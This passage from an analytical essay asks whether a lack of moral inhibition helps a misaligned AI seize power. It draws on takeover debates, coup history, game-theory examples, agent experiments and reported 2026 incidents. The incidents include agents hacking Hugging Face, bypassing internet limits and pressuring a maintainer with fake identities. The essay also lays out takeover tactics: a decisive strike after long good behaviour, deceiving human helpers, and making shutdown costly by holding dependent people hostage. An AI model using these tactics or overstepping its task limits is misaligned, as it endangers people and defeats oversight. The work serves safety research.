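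An AI can have some inhibitions and still be as dangerous as a ruthless one. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Kokotajlo describes an extreme case in which AI systems bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution, then build so many self-replicating factories on the ocean floor that the seas boil. Nearly everyone dies, though the AIs never aimed to kill them. An AI with a narrow inhibition against attacking people might still do this.

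If an AI has only a few routes to power, training can block them more easily. Carlsmith thinks that even fairly crude training that penalises obvious deception and harm might sometimes be enough. But developers cannot add inhibitions without limit, because a system averse to too many things will be useless.

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith writes that inhibitions become "much less relevant" when an AI has many easy routes to power. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have such routes if progress were very fast. But he doubts it would face the world as it is today, because slightly weaker AI systems would already have been improving computer security and monitoring their successors, and rival developers would have powerful systems of their own.

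If this is right, ruthlessness makes the most difference to an AI of middling power. A weak AI cannot take over whatever it is willing to do, and a very powerful one may not need to do anything it is averse to. An AI in between may be able to take over only through violence, but people and other AI systems can still fight back against an AI at that level of power.

### Whether trade would pay better than violence

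In the same comments, Barnett objected that violence may be a poor choice even for an AI that does not share human values. An AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. War would destroy resources and give everyone whose plans it threatened, including other AI systems, a reason to resist, and the losers might be shut down. Barnett expects any future war for control of the world to set one alliance of humans and AIs against another.

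He says explicitly that he is describing practical drawbacks, and his argument does not rely on conscience, so it applies to a ruthless AI as much as to any other. If lawful trade in the example above were worth 85 instead of 60, the less capable ruthless AI would stay peaceful too, because its best attack is worth only 80.

Kokotajlo replied that Barnett was really denying that takeover would be easy, because Carlsmith's framework already accounts for losses from fighting and the risk of defeat. Barnett answered that something can be easy and still not worth doing. He argued that as takeover gets easier, its advantage over compromise may shrink, possibly because people would offer better terms to an AI that could easily defeat them.

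Barnett also points out that people with different values live side by side without constantly trying to overpower one another. If different values were enough to cause violent takeovers, history would contain far more of them. Strong states trade with many weak neighbours they could conquer, but fear of other states, domestic opposition and moral scruples may deter conquest as much as the profits from trade do. A ruthless AI with no serious rivals would have none of those first three reasons for restraint.

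The main dispute is over how much a misaligned AI could gain by staying within the law. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay guesses that such an AI would see almost no value in its best peaceful option, because its goals would hardly overlap with human ones. Barnett assumes that it could become rich and spend the money as it liked. But AI systems cannot currently own property, and a developer who discovered that one had unintended goals would probably retrain it. An AI in that position would have to choose between takeover and the loss of its goals.

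### Why having more options can be a disadvantage

The simplest argument that ruthlessness helps an agent is that it only adds options. A ruthless agent can keep promises, spare prisoners and obey the law whenever a restrained agent would, and it can also kill when killing is useful. If it is competent, it should never do worse than a restrained agent, because it can always imitate one. Caesar's enemies, for example, accepted his pardons without needing to know whether he thought killing them would be wrong.

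This argument assumes that other people treat both agents alike. Schelling's house buyer got a better price by binding himself, because the seller knew about the bet. Similarly, an agent that cannot bring itself to betray a partner may receive offers that a ruthless agent does not.

The philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of morality on this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He began with situations in which everyone ends up worse off if each person directly pursues his own interest. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh summarises the theory as the claim that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because this brings the greatest benefit one can practically get from dealing with them. Gauthier called someone with this disposition a constrained maximiser, and someone who cheats whenever it pays a straightforward maximiser.

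The theory depends on how well people can recognise each other's dispositions. Suppose two people each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. A cheat who exploits an honest partner gets 3 and leaves the partner with 0. Two honest people recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, while a cheat fools an honest person with probability q. If half the population is honest, an honest person gets 1 + (p − q)/2 on average and a cheat gets 1 + q. Honest people therefore do better than cheats only if p is more than three times q. For example, if honest people recognise each other nine times in ten, cheats must fool them fewer than three times in ten.

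The share of honest people also matters. If only one person in ten is honest, p must be more than eleven times q, so honesty is an advantage only if cheats almost never succeed. An AI that deals mainly with ruthless systems would gain little from being trustworthy.

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank proposed that people can recognise honest partners by signs of emotion. Guilt and sympathy can make someone keep a bargain even when they would gain by cheating, and these feelings show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake. In an experiment by Frank and his colleagues, strangers who had talked for half an hour were better than chance at predicting who would cheat, though they made many mistakes.

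Frank's signals don't apply well to AI. A language model can write what an honest agent would say as easily as what a dishonest one would, and it has no facial expressions to reveal dishonesty. To judge its honesty, people would have to inspect the system, test it in staged situations or study its past behaviour.

Another invented example shows how much suspicion matters. A restrained agent gets 50 points. A ruthless agent gets 60 if nobody suspects it, because it can take opportunities that the restrained agent refuses. If others suspect it, they withhold trust or strike first, and it gets 40. When the chance of suspicion is 20 per cent, the ruthless agent averages 56. At 50 per cent it averages 50, the same as the restrained agent, and above that it does worse.

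The break-even point depends on what happens to a suspected AI and how much it would gain from undetected ruthlessness. If people switch off any AI they suspect, so that it gets nothing, ruthlessness stops being worth the risk once the chance of suspicion reaches about 17 per cent. If undetected ruthlessness would bring 200 instead of 60, that threshold would rise to 75 per cent, even if a suspected AI still got nothing.

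A ruthless agent that has to keep dealing with the same people is more likely to be exposed as time passes. If each dealing carries an independent 10 per cent risk of exposure, the agent will more likely than not have been exposed after seven. It can lower the risk by behaving well, but while it does so it gains no more than a restrained agent would. Ruthlessness is therefore most useful in a single decisive act after a long period of good behaviour.

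But restraint earns trust only if people can distinguish it from imitation. If people are equally suspicious of every AI, and a restrained AI also loses 20 when suspected, the ruthless AI stays 10 ahead no matter how suspicious people are. In this example, the restrained AI is better off only if people are more than 50 percentage points more likely to suspect the ruthless one. Accurate testing might therefore make ruthlessness a disadvantage, but general distrust of AI would not.

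It is uncertain how accurate such tests could be. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects developers to monitor the actions and even the thinking of AI systems much more closely than society can monitor people, though he accepts that this may be hard with superhuman systems. But Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that inspectors may miss a system's hidden loyalty to one person if the company that built it has more capable AI than they do. Inspectors would presumably have the same difficulty detecting a hidden lack of inhibitions.

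Exposure is probably more damaging for a misaligned AI than for a human plotter, although this too is an inference. Developers run many copies of the same AI, so if they catch one preparing an attack, they have reason to distrust all the others, while a ruler who catches one ruthless colonel has much less reason to suspect the next.

A reputation for ruthlessness can also be useful. In Conrad's *The Secret Agent*, the police leave a bomb-maker alone because they believe he would blow himself up along with anyone who tried to arrest him, and they cannot disarm him from a distance. An AI that people can switch off remotely gains nothing by frightening them, and gives them a reason to switch it off sooner.

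### Forces that would not refuse

Many of the usurpers and defenders in the historical cases failed because their own men would not shoot. According to Forethought, people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has historically been a crucial check on power, and fully autonomous weapons could remove that check. An army would not have to be fully automated for this to matter, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In Seoul in 2024, a colonel told reinforcements to stop at a bridge, but machines built to obey the president would have kept going.

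*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways in which armies and police limit how a government treats its people. They may overthrow a government that does too much harm to the population it recruits them from, or let someone else overthrow it. They can also refuse particular orders, as whole organisations or as individuals. Automation weakens both limits, and AI surveillance could help a state stop protests before they grow.

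Automation would weaken Sharp's argument about the ditch-diggers too, because a machine could dig the ditch. Forethought expects strikes and civil disobedience to become much less effective if AI systems can replace the people who take part.

Both works are mainly about governments, companies and ambitious people who control AI. A misaligned AI that wanted to use automated forces would first have to gain control of them, perhaps by hacking. Forethought also considers a human usurper who relies on AI systems without realising they are misaligned. His coup might succeed until the systems took power from him.

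Machines can also be built to refuse orders. Forethought recommends training military AI to refuse illegal orders, and raises the possibility of banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers, so that one corrupted supplier could not control enough weapons for a coup. A misaligned AI would then face something like a divided army. But if every weapon ran on copies of the same misaligned system, no unit would have moral restraints that the others lacked.

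An AI without robots would still need people to guard buildings, repair power lines and deliver parts. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which a group with AI advisers defeats a group without them. The advisers gradually become the real rulers, using the people who obey them to suppress those who do not. People could still stop such an AI by refusing to obey it, much as Iranians stopped the Shah.

A reputation for ruthlessness would probably make it harder for a misaligned AI to recruit human helpers. Forethought points out that after an AI-enabled coup, the new ruler could replace even his loyal supporters with machines. Anyone who understood this would have a reason not to help. Cortés's native allies had no such warning, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with them.

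An AI could avoid refusal by hiding its purpose. An electrician who thinks he is wiring an ordinary warehouse has no reason to refuse. Ruthlessness does give an AI an advantage here, because an AI with a strong inhibition against lying could not deceive its helpers. The plan would still fail if enough helpers discovered what they were working on before the AI could manage without them.

### Switching off a machine

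The defenders' reluctance to kill might protect an AI much less than it has protected human usurpers. The gunner at the Tuileries in 1792 dreaded firing on his brothers, but an engineer can cut the power to a data centre without killing anyone, so someone who would never shoot a demonstrator might do that without hesitation. No historical case tests this, so it remains a conjecture. Forethought suggests fitting autonomous weapons with a remote off-switch that humans control and that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

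But people might hesitate to switch off an AI that others depend on. If it ran hospitals, power grids and payments, switching it off could kill patients and leave families without money. In the earlier model of a clash, the defender gave way because of its horror of killing. If it cared as much about the harm a shutdown would cause, it would give way again.

Some people may also come to see switching off an AI as close to killing. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companions to take on many human roles, including romantic partner and therapist. Someone who has confided in such a system for years may see it as more than equipment.

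A ruthless AI could exploit its opponents' reluctance to harm people by making itself hard to remove without hurting anyone. Gandhi's followers risked their own lives to stop trains, whereas an AI could use the same tactic with other people's lives. An AI with a strong inhibition against endangering people would not do that deliberately, though it might become just as hard to remove by being useful. Ruthlessness gives an AI this advantage only if the defender has scruples, because holding people hostage doesn't work against someone who doesn't care about them.

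### Backlash against an AI

Backlash depends on survivors who can act, like the protesters who reached Myanmar's borderlands. An AI that won quickly and completely would leave nobody able to organise against it, so backlash is a weak protection against an AI with the kind of overwhelming advantage that Carlsmith describes.

A backlash against killing could matter a great deal if the AI's victory were slow or incomplete. An AI might control thousands of computers and still depend on people for electricity, cooling and spare parts. A few early killings could persuade governments that had been arguing about the danger to act together. Barnett expects other AI systems to join the resistance if a takeover would interfere with their own goals. The tsar lost the Petrograd garrison about a day after the shootings of February 1917, and an AI trying to win before a backlash formed might have no more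 time than that.

A misaligned AI would also have to know in advance that it could win at once. Anyone who follows Machiavelli's rule of striking in one blow faces the same difficulty. An AI might predict people's reactions better than a human usurper could, but it would have had no chance to rehearse taking over the world, and it might not know what defences people had kept secret. In Carlsmith's framework, this uncertainty lowers its chance of success and gives more weight to its aversion to failure.

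A ruthless AI might hold back for a long time for purely practical reasons, but only while it thought it could lose. Moral restraint would not depend on the odds in the same way, so it becomes more valuable to people as AI systems become more powerful, provided the systems cannot find a way around it.

### Misaligned AI that keeps its inhibitions

An AI can have goals its developers did not intend and still refuse to kill or deceive people to achieve them. Davidson argues that whether an agent seizes power depends more on its "deontological drive to cooperate" than on its long-term goals. He means a disposition to respect law, property and freedom even when breaking the rules would bring better results. Many goals would be easier to achieve with absolute power, so this drive is a large part of what prevents takeovers.

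Training might produce such a drive even if it failed to produce the right goals. Davidson points out that developers reward AI systems for appearing helpful, honest and kind, while evolution and everyday life have often rewarded people for selfishness. He considers current systems nicer than most humans and expects AI to be less prone to sadism and revenge than the kind of person who seizes power.

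He also gives reasons for doubt. Developers may increasingly train AI systems on long tasks, such as programming or research, in automated environments where the reward depends only on success. That could strengthen drives to finish the task and use resources well, while doing little to make the systems kinder. Developers may also accidentally reward systems for deceiving them. Some systems could keep more inhibitions than others, depending on their work. A system that counsels patients would probably receive more training in kindness than one that manages a factory.

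A takeover attempt would be evidence that training had failed. Davidson thinks it would be strong evidence that the AI was unwilling to cooperate and accept human control, but only moderate evidence that its other values were bad. An AI might seize power and still care about human welfare. In what he calls a rough research note, he leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

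His point about attempts resembles the selection problem in the study of coups. Suppose that out of 100 misaligned AI systems, 20 are ruthless and 80 have inhibitions. Half of the ruthless systems and one in twenty of the others attempt a takeover. That makes 10 attempts by ruthless systems and 4 by inhibited ones, so about 71 per cent of the attempts come from the ruthless minority. In this example, people who studied only the attempts would wrongly conclude that most misaligned AI systems are ruthless. They also could not infer that ruthlessness helps an AI to win, because these are counts of attempts, not successes.

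Developers may be able to change those proportions. Davidson suggests they could train a programming system in a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and sometimes judge how it treated them, instead of training it alone and scoring only its results. He thinks this would make the system less likely to attempt a takeover and more likely to create a good future if it succeeded.

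## What experiments and incidents show about ruthless AI agents

Changing how developers train AI systems will help only if the systems keep their inhibitions when restraint puts them at a disadvantage. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by putting AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal, into games where lying or doing harm can bring a reward. In some games, the agent also risks defeat or removal. The games show whether agents become less restrained under pressure, but they are less reliable evidence of whether this helps the agents succeed, because the designers decide what earns points.

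### The price of restraint in games

In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, an influential early test made up of 134 text adventure games with more than 572,000 scenarios. The player chooses from a list of actions, and labels record which ones involve killing, deception, theft or a gain in power. Researchers can then compare an agent's score with the harm it did.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested several agents on ten of these games. An agent trained by trial and error to score points won 29.7 per cent of the available points, while one that chose actions at random won 12 per cent. The trained agent also committed 62 per cent more ethical violations than the random one.

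Pan and colleagues also built an agent with an "artificial conscience". During training, a second model predicted which actions were harmful, and the agent learned to value those actions less. In the ten games, it won 27.7 per cent of the points and committed 6 per cent more violations than the random agent. The conscience reduced the agent's score by about a fifteenth and eliminated most of its violations above the random agent's level.

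Mujtaba and colleagues tried adding restraint after training. Their method combines the agent's action probabilities with those from a classifier that gives harmless actions higher probabilities. For example, with invented numbers, if the agent would kill 80 per cent of the time and the classifier 10 per cent, weighting them equally produces an agent that kills 45 per cent of the time. In the actual games, equal weighting cut violations to the random agent's level, but it also cut the score to 15.6 per cent.

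The difference probably arises because an agent trained with a conscience can learn other ways to win. An agent steered after training still follows a plan it learned without a conscience, but can no longer take some of the steps. If so, restraint reduces an agent's performance less when the agent learns it along with the task.

Steering agents away from killing also tended to make them deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer a lie as the milder option. This is a small example of Carlsmith's "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. When the researchers instead steered the conscience-trained agents towards harm, killing and deception rose almost to the level of the agent trained only for points.

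*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) gave nine language models business decisions in which the profitable choice was unethical. In one game, two AI companies decide each month whether to train on data that violates users' privacy. If only one does, it takes three-quarters of the new users. If both do, a scandal leaves them worse off than if neither had.

The share of moral choices ranged from 7.9 per cent for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Some versions of the games ended early if the model earned too little. In rounds where that could happen, Qwen always earned enough to survive, while GPT-4o-mini did so 52 per cent of the time.

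The study's rules made this result almost inevitable, so it is weaker evidence that ruthlessness is advantageous than it appears. In the main tests, the opponent either always cooperated or always cheated, whatever the model did. The model could not lose a partner by cheating or gain one by being honest, so the advantage that Gauthier claimed for honest people could not appear. The study also scored each choice against the best possible reply to that fixed opponent, so a model's moral score and its payoff add up to roughly 100 in every case.

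The models' willingness to accept lower payoffs is more informative. All nine cooperated more when the game came with a moral story than without one, and GPT-4o-mini's cooperation rate rose from 33 to 76 per cent. The models therefore had some restraint that did not come from calculating their own advantage, although it varied greatly between them. The threat of elimination or an uncooperative opponent also affected how morally some models behaved.

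### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

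| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games won against rivals** | 8 of 12 (67%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| **Won without a deadline** | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **Won with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| **Reached nuclear signalling or higher** | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| **Reached tactical nuclear use or higher** | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| **Reached threats of a strategic strike or higher** | 64% | 36% | 29% |
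| **Reached all-out nuclear war** | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The last four rows include games in which a model played against a copy of itself. Nuclear signalling means alerts and demonstrations without an attack. A threat to destroy the enemy's homeland ranks above using smaller nuclear weapons on the battlefield, so a model that only made such a threat would still count as having reached tactical use. The same problem affects the figure that press accounts often repeat, that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of the games. Real use was clearly common, but the published percentages do not fully separate it from threats.

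All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulation. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a broad campaign of nuclear strikes in another, but both became all-out war because the simulation sometimes replaced a choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents.

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. It reached the level of nuclear use every time and won six of eight games, whereas without a deadline it rarely reached that level and lost every game against a rival. It still showed some restraint when it chose the campaign of strikes, specifying military targets and ruling out population centres. Gemini, by contrast, threatened to launch against cities in one game.

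That campaign also shows how a reputation for restraint can help an attacker. For 18 turns, GPT-5.2 had mostly done less than it announced. Gemini predicted a conventional offensive based on that pattern, then lost when the strikes came on turn 19. The accident made the attack larger than GPT-5.2 had chosen, so it is uncertain whether the original choice would have won.

Claude used a similar approach throughout the tournament. Its low-level actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but once it moved to higher-level actions, it usually went further than it had announced.

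Escalation won games only when one side escalated further than the other. Claude escalated to about the same level with and without deadlines. It won all six games without a deadline but only two of the six with one, when GPT-5.2 was prepared to match or exceed that level. This fits the model of a clash described earlier.

The rules of the simulation favour this result. The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to how much more extreme its action is, and a large enough lead ends the game. An all-out strike counts as mutual destruction only if both sides launch one in the same turn. Both sides lose forces in the fighting, but deaths do not count against the winner. The win rates therefore show which models were ready to escalate, but they are not evidence that escalation would win a real crisis.

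Threats were much less effective at making an opponent back down. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which included signals and threats as well as strikes, and after 18 per cent of moves at or above the level of tactical use. Payne concludes that threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. Belief in a threat, which Schelling had argued was necessary for it to work, was not enough here. When two copies of Claude played each other, each considered the other's threats credible, but they still reached nuclear use by turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7.

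One reason may be that no model in any game chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. At most, a threat could make an opponent less aggressive. Several human rulers in similar difficulty, such as Louis-Philippe in 1848, gave up power.

Panda and Reddie (2026) object in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that such games produce data about language models, not about the people who would make decisions in a nuclear crisis. This is a serious problem for predicting human wars, but not for studying how AI agents behave.

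Their explanation for the escalation matters more here. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. A model that learned from these texts will have seen far more reasoning for escalation than against it. The simulation also briefed the models on two leaders loosely based on the early Cold War, one of them unpredictable and inclined to take risks. The models may have been playing the kind of character they had read about, and might act differently if they controlled real weapons.

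Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so the scenarios rather than the deadlines may have caused part of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior.

### Agents threatened with elimination

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested pressure more directly. Ten models read about a real event that had gone viral, then chose a meme (a humorous image) to post and an online community to post it in. Popular posts earned karma, a score based on users' votes. Some of the memes contained slurs, mocked people for a disability or religion, spread fabricated claims or called for violence.

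In the pressure condition, agents were given a higher karma target and told in the prompt that they would be removed from the simulation if they missed it. They were also told about a run of losses and blamed for it. All ten models chose harmful memes more often in this condition, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39 to 61 per cent. The agents made more harmful choices from the first round, rather than getting gradually worse as they lost karma.

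A follow-up test on three models examined the parts of the prompt separately. Threatening language, a higher target and an instruction to maximise karma each made no clear difference. The elimination rule raised the share of harmful choices from 29.6 to 38.8 per cent, even when it was worded calmly. The test was fairly small, so the true increase could be between 1 and 17 percentage points.

The same three models picked harmful memes even more often when they advised a client under the same pressure than when they played for themselves. A model can therefore drop its restraint without being concerned for its own survival. A threat to the person it is working for may be enough.

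The models also mentioned harm less often under pressure. GPT-5.1 mentioned a risk or concern every time it chose a harmful meme without the pressure, but only 43 per cent of the time with it. In a separate check, models judged 81 of 92 memes harmful outside the game, but acknowledged harm in only 49 of the same memes while playing under pressure. The study detected these concerns by searching for words such as "offensive" and "risky", a crude method. If the finding is right, people who monitor an agent by reading its explanations would get less warning when it is under pressure.

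In a tournament among all ten models, those that chose harmful memes more often generally did worse. The three that chose them least took the top three places, and the two that chose them most finished last. The pattern was weaker in the middle. Mistral Large chose harmful memes half the time but came fourth, ahead of two models that chose them 29 per cent of the time.

The rewards the designers set largely explain this result. Suppose a meme has a basic value of *b* and the agent posts it in the right community. A harmless meme earns 6*b*. A harmful one earns the same if it stays up, but 30 per cent of the time the simulation removes it and deducts 4*b*. On average, a harmful meme earns 3*b* (0.7 × 6*b* − 0.3 × 4*b*), half as much as a harmless one. Harmful memes started with a slightly higher basic value, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

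The study estimates that harmful memes would become competitive only if the removal rate fell below about 9 per cent. In 39 of the 98 events tested, the best harmful meme would earn less than the best harmless one even if nothing were removed. The tournament shows that harmful memes are not competitive under a fairly strict moderator, but the ranking might be different on a real platform that removed little and rewarded outrage.

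The agents also chose poorly by their own standard. A ruthless agent's extra options are useful only if it chooses well among them. An agent that cared only about karma and understood the rewards would have posted harmless memes. The agents knew that moderators might remove harmful posts but didn't know the full reward formula, so they may have relied on a general belief that offensive material is popular.

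When the researchers strengthened the penalty by raising the removal rate to 50 per cent, and told the agents, the share of harmful choices did not fall. The researchers also found that agents chose harmful memes 63 per cent of the time after a removal and 35 per cent after a round without one, and took this as evidence that punishment does not deter agents. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test with the higher removal rate, because the agents that choose harmful memes most often also have the most removals.

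A penalty can also help ruthless agents if they can use it against others. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated an advertising market, a chatbot market and a shared fishery. They made half the agents in each less trustworthy, either by instructing them to win at all costs or by training them on unrelated bad material such as insecure code and harmful medical advice. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and the simulation immediately removed any agent that was reported.

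In the two markets, the agents trained on bad material filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had taught them to. Law-abiding agents were eliminated nearly as fast as rule-breakers. In the fishery, the same kind of agent mostly filed truthful reports. Overfishing by others reduced its catch, so it gained by getting the real offenders removed.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried systems that tracked how reliable each agent's reports had been and punished repeated false reports more severely. The best system removed half as many innocent agents as the simple rule while catching the same share of guilty ones. This supports the earlier argument that restraint benefits an agent only when others can recognise it.

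### Unauthorised actions in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

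METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. They were not trying to gain lasting control of anything. Roughly 500 agents did not take part, but this does not show that they refused, since some may have had no reason or opportunity to join.

Anthropic was affected as well as OpenAI. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly.

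The UK government's AI Security Institute tested AI agents in a simulated environment. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with some of its safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs by tampering with software that others relied on. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. An agent in the tests also used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a program.

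The agents in these incidents overstepped their limits while working on tasks people had given them. None of the incidents was a bid for power, and nobody has shown that the agents wanted to rule anyone or were willing to kill. But the same conduct would be useful in a takeover. An agent that will deceive a maintainer to get its code accepted lacks one of the inhibitions that might stop it from deceiving the people whose help it would need to seize power.

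They also cannot show how often such conduct succeeds. The public knows only about actions that someone detected and disclosed, so the record is biased towards failures.

### Pauses as a form of backlash

The agents' actions led their developers to restrict them. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than two months after the break-in.

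OpenAI's next response was more severe. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and paused all other tool-use training of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks.

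This resembles backlash, since the agents and related systems lost trust and access because of what the agents did. It also supports the suggestion that exposure harms an AI more than it harms a human plotter. One agent's escape from its restrictions contributed to a pause that covered other training runs.

The resemblance is limited, because OpenAI had commercial and legal reasons to act and still controlled its systems. The pauses were a developer's precautions, not resistance by people under attack. In early October the company still said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

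It is also unclear whether the prospect of such a reaction would restrain an agent. A calculating agent might stay within its limits to avoid a pause, or take more care not to be caught. The agents in *MemeEconomy* did neither when the penalty for harmful posts became more likely. They kept making choices that lost them points, so a developer could not have relied on their self-interest to restrain them.
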